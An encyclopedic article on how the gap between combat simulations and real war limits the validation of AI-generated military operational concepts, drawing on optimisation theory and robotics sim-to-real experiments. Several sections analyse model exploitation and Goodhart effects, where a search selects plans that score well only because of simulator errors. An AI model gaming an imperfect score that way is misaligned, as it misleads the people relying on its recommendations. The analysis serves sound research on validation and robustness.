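# The simulation-to-reality gap as a limit on validating AI-designed operational concepts

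## Operational concepts, validation and the gap between simulation and reality

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between a simulated environment and the real one it represents. Engineers know it mainly from robotics, where a robot that walks well in simulation may fall over on a real floor. It also matters in military planning, because armed forces use simulated combat to try out new ways of fighting that they cannot test in war during peacetime. AI systems can generate and simulate these ideas far faster than an army can rehearse them in the field. How well success in simulation predicts success in combat depends on the size and nature of the gap.

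### What an operational concept is

An operational concept describes in general terms how a military force will combine and use its parts to achieve an aim. Echevarria (2016), in *Operational Concepts and Military Strength*, calls such concepts "generic schemes of maneuver". According to *The New Generation of Operational Concepts*, in Small Wars Journal, US military publications still had no formal definition of the term after almost forty years.

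AirLand Battle, which became the foundation of US military doctrine in 1982, is the standard example of an operational concept. It was designed to counter an attack in Central Europe by a larger Soviet-style army. Armoured and mechanised units would block and channel the first wave, while helicopters and aircraft struck deeper, mainly at the command posts of the second and third waves.

A course of action is a plan that names the forces, routes, timing and targets for one military problem. The plan for defeating the Iraqi army in 1991 was a course of action based on AirLand Battle. A tactic is smaller still. It is a way for units to move and fight in relation to one another during an engagement. The *Wargaming Handbook* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2017) describes one that German submarines used in the Second World War, when they slipped inside a convoy at night and took cover among the ships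 they meant to sink.

Every operational concept includes an assumption about how the enemy will behave. AirLand Battle relied on a template of how Soviet forces were expected to attack to time its deep strikes, and as Echevarria points out, nobody ever tested the concept against the Warsaw Pact. Its great success came in a desert against a different army, which is decent evidence that the concept was sound in general but rather weak evidence that it would have worked in Germany. Effects-Based Operations, a later American concept, was meant to give political leaders a choice of outcomes that precise force could bring about. Coalition forces tried versions of it in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. They readily destroyed equipment and cut communications, but the further effects on the enemy mostly failed to appear. General James Mattis shelved the concept in 2008 because he judged it unsuited to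 war's unpredictability.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance for Developing and Implementing Joint Concepts* (2016) describes concepts as "promising, but unproven, ideas" that need rigorous testing. Armies sometimes adopt concepts before testing them. Kaine Meshkin, a US Army doctrine developer, writes for the Modern War Institute that NATO leaders pushed a new "multidomain" concept into the alliance's doctrine before anyone had validated it. The doctrine writers, unsure what it meant for actual operations, often copied the concept paper word for word.

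### What a combat simulation contains

A model is a simplified representation of some part of the world, and a simulation runs a model forward in time. *Tutorial on the Engineering Principles of Combat Modeling and Distributed Simulation* (Tolk, 2019) lists the usual parts of a combat simulation: an environment, movement, sensing, weapons effects, communications and decision making. Programmers typically divide the terrain into cells and give each one attributes such as height, cover and soil type. The simulation then calculates a vehicle's speed from the cell's attributes and the vehicle's own weight, power and brakes. A simulated sensor detects a target if it can register some property, such as heat, that the target shows and the background does not.

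Weapons effects come down to probabilities. For a gun that fires directly at a visible target, the chance that one shot kills is

$$P_k = P_h \times P_{k|h}$$

where $P_h$ is the chance of a hit and $P_{k|h}$ is the chance that a hit destroys the target. After $n$ shots the chance of a kill is $1-(1-P_k)^n$. If half of all shots hit and 60 percent of hits kill, one shot succeeds with probability 0.3 and three shots with probability 0.66. The formula for several shots treats each as independent of the last. That is a choice by the modeller, and a gunner with a misaligned sight will miss three times for the same reason.

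Simulations of large battles often skip individual shots and compute losses for whole units from equations that Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. If each side loses strength in proportion to the number of enemy shooters, then

$$l_b\,(B_0^2 - B^2) = l_r\,(R_0^2 - R^2)$$

where $B_0$ and $R_0$ are the starting strengths of Blue and Red, $B$ and $R$ are their strengths later on, and $l_b$ and $l_r$ measure how effectively each side shoots. Suppose 2,000 Blue tanks meet 1,000 equally good Red ones and both fight to the finish. Blue ends with about 1,730. Nobody in the equation gets lost, panics or surrenders. Critics have complained about such assumptions for a long time, but as Tolk notes, they have not agreed on a replacement with an equally solid mathematical basis.

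Human behaviour is the least certain part of a simulation. A veteran unit under fire may slow down to work out what is happening, while a new one may panic and rush forward. According to Tolk, the simulation engineer and the customer decide together which of these the simulated unit will do. The problem is worse for the opponent, which can be a fixed script, a program that adapts, or a person. In *Analytical Methods for Studies and Experiments on "Transforming the Force"*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Davis, Bigelow and McEver (1999) argued that military officers had good reason to distrust scripted opponents.

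### Constructive simulations, wargames and live exercises

In a constructive simulation, simulated people operate simulated equipment. Once somebody has built it, a computer can run it again and again with small variations. A live exercise puts real troops in the field with real equipment, and only the operation is pretend. (Between them lies virtual simulation, such as a real pilot in a flight simulator.)

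The UK Ministry of Defence defines a wargame as a warfare model in which events "affect, and are affected by, the decisions made by the players", and treats a thinking adversary as perhaps its most important feature. Computers may adjudicate, or work out the results of the players' moves, but the computation alone is not a wargame. Because people choose differently each time, no wargame repeats exactly. The Ministry cautions that a wargame can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable.

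Faster computers affect the three methods very differently. Constructive simulation speeds up with the hardware. A live exercise hardly speeds up at all, because trucks still take just as long to drive the same distance. A wargame speeds up if AI agents replace the players, but it then has no human opponent and is, by the definitions above, a constructive simulation.

### Verification and validation

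Verification establishes that a simulation program does what its designers specified. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines validation as the process of determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". Tolk expresses the distinction as two questions: did we build the simulation correctly, and did we build the correct simulation? A program that solves Lanchester's equations flawlessly passes verification, but validation is still needed to determine whether a general can learn anything from it about next month's battle.

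Because validation depends on intended use, a model that is good enough for training headquarters staff or comparing two types of armour cannot be assumed to be reliable for evaluating new ways to fight. An AI system searching for unfamiliar concepts will tend to steer the simulation into situations that its builders never checked. Validation also needs a referent, the Department of Defense's term for a body of knowledge about the thing modelled. This knowledge is easy to get for a tank's fuel consumption, but it hardly exists for a war between two powers that have never fought each other with the weapons being modelled.

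Validating an operational concept requires showing that the model used to test it matches the world well enough and that the concept works in that world. A validated model can provide some of the evidence that the concept works, but the rest has to come from elsewhere.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

Robotics has the cleanest vocabulary here. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities that people often run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one: in how the world changes after an action, and in what the sensors report. The performance gap belongs to a particular policy, meaning a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Write $J_{sim}(\pi)$ for the average score of policy $\pi$ in simulation and $J_{real}(\pi)$ for its average score in reality. The performance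 gap is then

$$G(\pi) = \left|\,J_{sim}(\pi) - J_{real}(\pi)\,\right|$$

The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, provided the policy does not depend on the details that the simulator gets wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues stress that nobody can build an exact replica of the world and that successful transfer does not require one. The fact that simulations of war are unrealistic therefore does not by itself show that an operational concept designed in simulation will fail in practice.

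Predicting an absolute result is also a different task from ranking options correctly. Suppose a simulator gives concept A an 80 percent chance of victory and concept B 60 percent, when the true figures are 50 and 30. Both estimates are 30 points too high, but the simulator still ranks the better concept first. If it gives concept C 62 percent and concept D 60, when the true figures are 56 and 61, the errors are much smaller but the ranking is wrong. The ranking is certain to hold only when the simulated lead exceeds the sum of the two performance gaps. Otherwise, it depends on whether the errors run in the same direction. An automated search for the highest simulated score adds to the risk of choosing the wrong option, since it can select options that score well only because of the simulator's errors, which researchers call model exploitation.

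Whether a user needs a ranking or an absolute figure depends on the decision. A good ranking is enough for an officer choosing among plans for a battle that will happen anyway. A government deciding whether to start a war needs the absolute figure, because the best of ten plans may still lose. That figure is also harder to check, because a war happens only once and can't be repeated the way a laboratory can run a robot five hundred times and count the falls.

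### Friction, and four ways to fail

In *On War*, the nineteenth-century Prussian general Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the sum of accidents, fears, fatigues, errors and uncertainties in war. He thought it was the only idea that broadly captures the difference between real war and war on paper. He wrote that "everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult", and compared a commander to a traveller who expects two easy stages before nightfall, then finds no fresh horses, bad roads and a dark night, and is glad to arrive at all. Any individual in an army can cause a delay, and danger and exhaustion make each of them worse at his job.

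Adding random noise to a simulation can reproduce some of the friction of war, and the UK Ministry of Defence recommends dice, hidden movement and random events for this purpose. But random noise can miss failures that share a cause. In Clausewitz's example, fog hides the enemy, stops a battery from firing at the right moment and keeps a report from reaching the general. Independent delays tend to average out across a large force, but delays with a common cause do not. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the same weakness in robot simulators, which typically ignore random disturbances or reduce them to simple statistical noise without the correlations found in reality. Exercises help somewhat. Clausewitz judged peacetime manoeuvres a "weak substitute" for experience of war, but still a valuable advantage over an enemy who had drilled only by routine.

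A concept that wins in simulation can fail outside it in four ways, one of which is that the simulator leaves out friction. This omission does most harm to concepts that depend on timing. If the simulator does not penalise delay, a search for the best plan will presumably favour plans in which everything must arrive at the same time.

The simulator may also have the physics or the terrain wrong. Ground that the map marks as firm may turn to mud, or a missile's seeker may perform worse in humid air than it does in the model. These errors are the easiest of the four to correct, because an army can fire its weapons on a range and drive its vehicles across similar terrain, though enemy equipment and territory are harder to measure.

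The opponent may also behave differently from the simulated one. Echevarria writes that AirLand Battle "would have become unhinged" if the Warsaw Pact had managed to depart significantly from the expected template, though the concept might not have failed outright. Robotics has a mild version of this problem. Designers simulate people as simple agents with preset movements, and a policy can learn to exploit habits that real people lack. The Department of Defense gives the Defense Intelligence Agency the final say on whether models represent foreign forces accurately. The agency must rely on studying those forces because it cannot include them in tests.

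Finally, the opponent may deceive. A decoy that gives off the right heat meets all the sensor model's conditions for a real target. Unlike behaviour that is merely unexpected, deception also distorts the evidence modellers use to build the simulator. If an enemy conceals half its launchers and displays dummies in peacetime, a more detailed simulation will reproduce the false picture in more detail, and the model will seem correct when checked against the available intelligence.

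### Why this bears on the pace of change

Armed forces often own a weapon for years before they learn to get the most out of it, partly because they are uncertain which new way of fighting would work. In the American system that Echevarria describes, a joint concept can take 18 to 24 months to win approval, and the work of identifying the changes it requires in doctrine, training and equipment begins only after that.

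AI could shorten this delay, and armed forces are already testing AI systems that draft courses of action. Robotics simulators can now simulate thousands of robots in parallel. If something similar worked for operational concepts, and if success in simulation were enough to justify acting on the result, a state might within weeks find a much better use for weapons it already has. Its rivals would see no new factories or missiles to warn them. Retraining the force would still take time, but most of the long period of trial and error would disappear.

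If simulation is not enough to validate a concept, validation can go only as fast as live tests or war allow. Davis and colleagues expected large field experiments to remain sparse, and thought that they seldom prove a concept alone because each covers so few circumstances. Models can cover far more, but some facts, such as how well command and control works in practice, come only from the field. Faster simulation still helps by cutting a thousand candidates to a handful worth testing, and the remaining delay depends on how many real trials that handful needs. Those trials can expose errors in a model's physics and much of the friction in carrying out the concept. They reveal much less about an enemy who is absent from the exercise and may be hiding its intentions, so how quickly a concept can be validated depends largely on how far the enemy's actions determine its success.

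## What theory says about optimising in an imperfect simulator

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose an AI system tries 1,000 operational concepts in a simulator and recommends the one with the highest score. Even if the simulator overrates concepts no more often than it underrates them, the winning score will probably be too high, because the top concept usually got there partly by being good and partly because the simulator's errors favoured it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it comes from picking the maximum, even when no single estimate is biased.

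In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate carries an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who takes it at face value should expect to end up 0.85 short. Real differences between the options reduce this disappointment. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction; the original paper gave 0.22. In that case, the best option has the highest estimate 73 percent of the time.

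The more concepts a search compares, the further the winner's true value tends to fall short of its simulated score. If the concepts' true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the simulator adds an independent, normally distributed error, the winner performs roughly as follows.

| Concepts tried | Standard deviation of error | Winner's score in simulation | Winner's true value |
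|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

A concept picked at random is worth zero on average, so selection helps in every row, but the winner's score is a poor guide to how much. For a search of the same size, the worse simulator produces a winner with a higher score and a lower true value. With the error at 3, a search a thousand times larger raises the winner's true value by only half, while cutting the error to 1 more than doubles it, to 2.3. Reaching 2.3 by search alone would take more than two trillion concepts.

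Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each score before believing it. If the error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected true value of a concept that scores $s$ in this example is

$$E[v \mid s] = \frac{s}{1+\sigma^2}$$

Shrinking the scores can change their ranking only if the simulator is less reliable for some concepts than for others, because otherwise every score shrinks by the same factor. A conventional concept that scores 3 with an error of $\sigma = 1$ is worth 1.5 on average, while a strange one that scores 6 with an error of $\sigma = 3$ is worth only 0.6. The analyst has to know $\sigma$ to make this correction, and that requires some comparison with the real world.

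Bell curves also rule out very large errors almost entirely, which is optimistic for software, where a bug or a missing rule can inflate a score enormously. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a paper on training language models against imperfect scores, proved that the benefit of hard selection depends on the tails. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the bar for selection eventually returns the expected true value to the average of the unselected pool. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, raising the bar increases the expected true value without limit.

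A larger search can do worse than a smaller one. Suppose that one of the 1,000 concepts with an error of 1 is average but triggers a bug that adds 20 points to its simulated score. A search of all 1,000 picks that concept almost every time and gains nothing. A search of ten concepts drawn at random misses the bug 99% of the time and finds a concept worth about 1.1.

The reassuring half of the result requires error to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues accept that this seems not to hold in practice. The discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the online post from which their paper grew, includes a counterexample. In it, a simulator is exactly right about very good and very bad concepts but makes normally distributed errors about middling ones. If those errors are large enough, an extremely high score nearly always belongs to a middling concept that the simulator overrated.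 Another objection there is that a measure usually works in the ordinary cases that suggested it and breaks down in unusual ones, so its errors are not independent noise. That objection fits combat models well, since an AI system looking for new ways to fight is looking for unusual cases.

### How small errors add up over a campaign

Campaigns unfold step by step, so an error about one step changes the situation at the next. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, is the basic result on how such errors accumulate. If a simulator is never far wrong about what happens next, its estimate of a policy's total result cannot be very far wrong either, but the possible error grows roughly with the square of the number of steps that matter. This is because each step can introduce a new error, and each error can affect all the remaining steps.

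Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the usual proof overcounts error because it counts further divergence after a simulated campaign has already diverged from the real one. Let $\delta$ be the per-step error, the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next situation. After $t$ steps, simulation and reality still overlap by at least $(1-\delta)^t$. If the error is 1 percent, the guaranteed overlap is 90 percent after ten steps and 37 percent after a hundred.

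Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point and the simulator awards the points correctly. Let $H$ be the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead still count for much. Lobel and Parr's bound then simplifies to

$$\left|J_{sim}(\pi) - J_{real}(\pi)\right| \le H\,\frac{(H-1)\,\delta}{1+(H-1)\,\delta}$$

With a per-step error of 1 percent, the estimate can be off by about 8 percent of the maximum total at a horizon of 10 steps, 50 percent at 100 steps and 91 percent at 1,000.

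These are worst cases, but the example that reaches the bound is plausible. In it, a force earns a point at every step unless it falls into a second state, where it earns nothing from then on. If the real chance of falling is 1 percent per step and the simulator leaves it out, the simulator's estimate is wrong by the full amount the bound allows. An army that can lose its cohesion and not recover it resembles this fairly well, and combat models tend to leave out this kind of friction.

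The policy that performs best in simulation can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the error in the simulator's estimates, because the simulator may overestimate the chosen policy and underestimate the best one. Over 100 steps with 1 percent error per step, the bound allows a loss of 99 percent of the maximum total reward, which is effectively no guarantee.

### When a simulator ranks plans in the wrong order

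A choice between plans needs only the right ranking, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, takes that up directly. In its definition, a simulator is exploitable if there is some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{real}(\pi) > J_{real}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{sim}(\pi') > J_{sim}(\pi)$$

The main theorem is that, under fairly mild conditions, every simulator with an imperfect ranking contains such a pair. The numbers of situations and actions must be finite, and every situation must be reachable. Some policies must differ in value, both in the simulator and in reality. It must also be possible to adjust the policies slightly in every direction, such as by sending the reserve north 51 percent of the time instead of 50.

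The theorem adds two things to the near-tautology that an imperfect ranking must contain some mistake. First, the simulator's only fault cannot be that it scores unequal policies as equal. Second, its mistakes cannot be confined to bad policies. They occur among policies arbitrarily close to the best, and among policies that hardly randomise at all.

The proof compares each policy's value in the simulator with its value in reality. If a small change to a policy raises one value and lowers the other, the simulator ranks the original and changed policies in the wrong order. If the two values instead rise and fall together throughout even a small region of policies, the two rankings must agree everywhere, because each value is a ratio of polynomials. So if the simulator's ranking differs from the real one anywhere, every region contains wrongly ranked pairs.

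The theorem does not show that these pairs are important or that an optimiser will find a bad one. The two policies in a pair may differ by a trivial amount, and according to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. The theorem does not cover a staff comparing three fixed courses of action, although nobody has found a general condition that keeps finite lists safe. It also leaves out hidden information, whereas a commander sees only part of the battlefield.

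To separate serious reversals from trivial ones, the paper adds a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A reversal counts only if the real lead and the false simulated lead both exceed $\varepsilon$. For that to happen, the simulator must have misjudged at least one of the two policies by more than $\varepsilon$. Setting Lobel and Parr's bound equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for the horizon therefore gives the longest horizon at which no serious reversal can occur:

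$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

At a tolerance of 1, the value of one perfect step, the safe horizon reduces to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A per-step error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold. If a step is an hour of fighting, the guarantee grows from 11 hours to about four days.

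A fixed tolerance is strict for long campaigns, where a commander would accept a larger absolute loss. If the tolerance is instead a tenth of the maximum total, the same bound gives about 12 steps at the larger error and about 1,100 at the smaller one, so a very accurate simulator could support long plans. But $\delta$ measures the worst error anywhere in the model. If the simulator is half wrong about one thing, such as how a surrounded garrison behaves, $\delta$ is 0.5 overall and the safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 falls to 2.4 steps. Beyond that horizon, a particular simulator may still rank plans well, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

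### Transfer without real data

The results so far concern a single simulator. Robot engineers often train across many simulators, each with different friction, weights and delays. This is called domain randomization, and the next section describes how well it works in practice.

Averaging over several simulators reduces the optimizer's curse but does not remove it. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) proved in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* that a policy tuned to a finite sample of simulators scores higher on that sample, on average, than the best policy would score across the whole family from which the sample came. The bias shrinks as the sample grows, but only relative to that family, so averaging cannot remove a flaw that all the simulators share.

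Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* that a policy can transfer to the real world with no real-world training data, a far more hopeful result than the exploitation theorem. Their simulator is a set of $M$ possible worlds, one of which is the real one, but the trainer does not know which. The trainer finds the policy with the best average score over all $M$ worlds, and this policy may use its memory of everything that has happened so far. Chen and colleagues bound the policy's shortfall, which is how much less it earns in the real world over $H$ steps than the best policy for that world would.

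The shortfall could in principle be as large as $H$. If any two of the worlds differ clearly in at least one situation, it grows only with the cube of the logarithm of $H$. Without that condition it is at most of the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

where $D$ is the number of steps that getting from any situation to any other takes on average, given the right policy. Leaving the logarithm aside, a campaign four times as long has only twice the shortfall, so the loss per step halves. Chen and colleagues also proved that no policy can improve on the square root of $H$ in general, because some sets of worlds impose a shortfall of at least the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$ on every policy.

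Longer campaigns help in Chen's theory and hurt in the other because Chen's policy has memory. It uses its early steps to identify which world it is in, then adapts. Without memory it could not do this, and its worst-case loss per step would not fall as the campaign lengthened. "No real data" is therefore accurate for the training but not quite accurate for the whole process, since the policy starts collecting real data as soon as it is deployed. A military version would have to identify the conditions of the battle correctly and change its behaviour in time.

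The guarantee may also take a very long time to become useful. The theorems leave out constant factors, but if these are set to 1, with 100 worlds and a $D$ of 40, the upper bound drops below $H$ only after tens of billions of steps. Under the same assumption, the lower bound implies that for some sets of 100 worlds every policy would fail for the first few thousand steps. The actual number of steps needed for a particular set could fall anywhere between these figures, or below both if the set is easy, so the theorem shows that transfer is possible but gives very little indication of how long it would take.

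### Whether the assumptions hold in war

Chen and colleagues assume that the real world is one of the simulated ones. This is often reasonable for weapons and terrain, because an army can test them in peacetime and the simulators can cover whatever range the tests leave uncertain.

No comparable parameter captures enemy behaviour. A modeller can vary an opponent's aggression or reaction time, but the real opponent may do something that no setting of those parameters produces. Institutional habits make this worse. In 2010, Paul Davis of RAND complained that organisations commonly avoid soft factors in their models and deal with uncertainty by obsessing over standard cases. A family of simulators built that way would include only variations on the expected war.

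Widening the family of simulators is the natural response, but it weakens the guarantee. For infinite families, Chen and colleagues give a bound whose main term is inversely proportional to the chance that a randomly drawn simulator resembles reality. If six independent features of the enemy each have ten equally likely settings, only one simulator in a million gets all six right. A wider family is more likely to include the real war, but most of the training is then on wars that will not happen. Features that hardly affect the outcome do not add to this problem, so its size depends on how many features the concept is sensitive to.

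The other assumption is that $D$ is finite, which means that every mistake can be undone. This is reasonable for a robot arm, which can move back to where it started. Chen and colleagues constructed a case without this assumption in which the shortfall grows in proportion to $H$, which is as bad as the worst possible policy up to a constant factor. If trying the wrong road first destroys the vehicle, the policy can't use what it learned to take the right one.

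Many actions in war cannot be undone. A destroyed brigade may take longer to replace than the war lasts, and an attacker achieves surprise only once. But the assumption that mistakes are recoverable holds better for some actions than for others. A unit that loses a few cheap drones to jamming can change frequency and try again the next day, and a commander who probes with small forces can recover from most mistakes. The theory therefore gives more support to concepts that begin with small, repeatable actions than to a single decisive blow. This is a problem for anyone hoping to win quickly with an untried concept, because a decisive blow requires the most confidence in advance.

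### Enemies who respond to the strategy itself

Chen's possible worlds also stay fixed once a campaign begins. But a watchful enemy can behave as it would in one of them until the attacking force has concluded which world it faces, then switch to behaving as it would in another.

Economists met a related problem in their models. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated from past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of new policies, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Fort Knox, the American gold depository, is a common illustration. Nobody has ever robbed it, so the record shows no link between the number of guards and the number of robberies. A careless analyst would conclude that removing the guards would save money without leading to robberies.

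The Lucas critique applies even to a simulator that predicts perfectly how an enemy fights today. Such a simulator could still mislead about a new concept, because the enemy will fight differently once it meets that concept. Checking the simulator against past battles would not reveal this problem. The exploitation theorem does not cover this case, because it compares a simulator with a reality whose rules do not depend on the chosen policy.

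Lucas's followers tried to model the things that don't change when policy does, such as people's aims, technology and resources. The military equivalent is to represent the enemy's fuel, munitions and geography, and then let the simulated enemy search for its best reply. This is better than using a scripted opponent. If the two sides' aims are directly opposed, a strategy does at least as well against any other reply as it does against the best one. But the search covers only replies that the simulator can represent, and an enemy in trouble has a strong incentive to invent others.

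Machine learning has its own version of the critique. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied models whose use changes the data they predict. They called a model performatively stable if it is still the best choice for the data that its own use brings about, and found conditions under which repeated retraining reaches such a point. Under weaker assumptions, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods converges to stability however the world reacts. These are the methods whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) addresses how to reach stability with few deployments.

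A deployment for a loan company is a new scoring rule, while for an army it is a battle, or at least an operation that the enemy notices. Fast retraining between deployments doesn't remove the need for the actual enemy to take part, because the loop depends on acting and watching the reaction. Stability is also a weak standard, since it requires only that no other available choice would do better given how the enemy now responds, which can be true of a bloody stalemate.

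### Training simulators to resist exploitation

Several older methods are meant to keep an optimiser away from a simulator's weak points. One is to train several models on the same data and distrust any plan on which they disagree. Another is to penalise plans that stray from conditions for which real data exist, but this steers the search back towards familiar ways of fighting when the aim is to find unfamiliar ones. Robust control, a method from engineering, plans for the worst case within a stated range of conditions, and it requires someone to state that range correctly.

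Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, train the simulator itself to withstand the search. Simulator builders usually minimise average prediction error, but a simulator that is right 99 percent of the time can still fail on one event that a policy learns to trigger again and again. Dann and colleagues set up a contest instead. One player looks for the policy whose simulated and real values differ most, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference:

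$$\min_{sim}\,\max_{\pi}\,\left|J_{real}(\pi) - J_{sim}(\pi)\right|$$

Searching directly for the worst policy would be very hard, but the search is provably equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the agent earns reward for finding the simulator's one-step errors. The policies it finds show where to collect more real data. In experiments on continuous control tasks, the method cut prediction error in the regions that mattered for strategy by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained purely in the improved simulator came close to the best real performance.

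An improvement of that size is useful, but not enough for long campaigns. If the worst per-step error fell by the same factor from 0.01, the safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 would rise from 11 steps to between 13 and 16. Conditions in the experiments were also much easier than in war, because the method could measure the real environment again whenever it needed to.

An army could still use the approach for the parts of a concept that it can test. A program could search for the assumption that a winning concept depends on most, such as the speed of a river crossing or the reliability of a data link under jamming. Engineers could then test that assumption first, which would make better use of scarce field trials.

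## Experiments that move robots from simulation to the real world

Robotics offers unusually good evidence on how far success in simulation carries over to reality, because researchers can repeat a trial the same afternoon and a failure usually does little damage. The results are mostly much better than the theoretical worst case, but the tasks differ from a battle in ways that probably explain much of the success.

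### Where robot simulators go wrong

Aljalbout and colleagues treat the reality gap as many smaller gaps, and contact causes some of the worst. When a real gripper closes on a cup, the surfaces deform, friction changes with speed, and the cup may stick, slip and stick again. To compute contact quickly, simulators usually model it as single points or simple springs, so a policy trained in simulation may drop a real cup.

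Actuators, the motors and other parts that move a robot, also fall short of their simulated versions. A motor's torque depends on battery voltage, which sags under heavy load and varies with the battery's temperature and age. Few simulators include the battery, so when a real robot is working hardest, it has less force available than the simulated robot its policy was trained on. Wear loosens joints and makes parts less stiff, so a simulator that matched the new robot gradually becomes less accurate.

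Sensors also add errors and delays. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes a small aircraft trained to chase other drones using one camera in its nose. The researchers had to write the camera's faults into the simulator by hand. A real detector loses its target for stretches of video, and it may mark the fuselage but miss the wings for a second at a time. Its output also arrives late, so if the aircraft has turned in the meantime, the target seems to lie in the wrong direction. At first the simulator had mainly independent noise and single-frame dropouts, which the aircraft's tracking software easily smoothed out. Once the dropouts came in clusters, the policy learned to fly cautiously. Connected errors were harder to overcome than independent ones, which is also true of friction in war.

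### Calibration, randomization and learned corrections

Researchers usually start by calibrating the simulator. Van Hamersveld and colleagues flew their aircraft three times, recorded how it responded to its controls, and used regression to find the aerodynamic coefficients that best fit the recordings. The fit was mediocre, scoring up to 0.8 for lift but never more than 0.13 for side force, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They judged this good enough to start training because they planned to make the policy tolerant of such errors.

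That tolerance came from domain randomization. Each simulated flight used new random values for the aircraft's properties, eventually up to 30 percent above or below the calibrated figures, so the policy could not rely on one exact aircraft. Calibration complements randomization by showing where to centre the simulated range, and the bounds in the previous section help only if the real system lies inside that range. Randomization reduces performance, since a policy that must fly every aircraft in the range flies each one less well than a policy trained for that aircraft alone. Van Hamersveld and colleagues were not sure that they needed as much as 30 percent.

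A third remedy is a residual model, which learns the simulator's mistakes. Engineers run the robot and record its state $s_t$, its action $a_t$ and what happened next. They have the simulator predict each next state, subtract the prediction from the recording, and train a second model $r$ to predict the difference. The corrected simulator is

$$s_{t+1} = f_{sim}(s_t, a_t) + r(s_t, a_t)$$

and the policy then trains again inside it. The correction is reliable only near situations that the robot visited during the recordings, so a policy that learns to fly much faster may outrun it.

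Mixed training, or sim-real co-training, gives the policy simulated and real examples together and minimises a weighted sum of its errors on the two:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{sim} + \alpha\,L_{real}$$

The simulated examples supply variety. The real ones penalise any habit that works only in the simulator, and the weight $\alpha$ decides how heavily.

Some teams also simplify the policy's visual input. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-rotor drone to tilt and fly quickly through a narrow slot. They reduced each camera image to a two-tone picture of the slot's marker, so the simulator did not have to reproduce real light and texture. The drone is 10 centimetres high and the slot 20 centimetres wide, which leaves 5 centimetres on each side. After training in simulation with many kinds of randomization, the drone got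 through in 29 of 30 real attempts when the slot was rolled by up to 60 degrees, and in 27 of 30 at steeper angles. A separate policy for slots that leaned forwards or backwards succeeded in all 15 attempts at 30 degrees but only 11 of 15 at 60. The drone had no direct measurement of its own speed, and it sometimes lost sight of the marker just before reaching the slot.

### Drone racing

In 2023 an autonomous system called Swift reached the level of the best human drone racers, who steer through a course of gates using live video from a camera on the drone. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained Swift's policy in simulation and used data from real flights to build residual models of the drone's motion and of the errors in its estimate of its own position. Swift won several races against each of three human champions,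 two of them world champions of international leagues. This is strong evidence for simulation corrected with data from real flights, but weaker evidence for simulation alone.

A drone race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 was a harder test. *MonoRace* (2026) describes the winning system, which a team at Delft University of Technology built. The course had 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres across, in a hall of 100 by 30 metres, and the organisers banned all external positioning aids. Each drone carried only a forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), which describes another system for the same competition. The organisers also supplied the drones, so the Delft system had to run on unfamiliar hardware, as 张 (2026) reported in *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*. A small neural network sent commands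 straight to the motors 500 times a second, and the drone reached 100 kilometres an hour.

MonoRace won the individual time trial, the straight-line drag race and the knockout against human pilots, where it beat three former world champions. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) covered the victory in October 2026, eighteen months after the race and around the time *Science Robotics* published the research.

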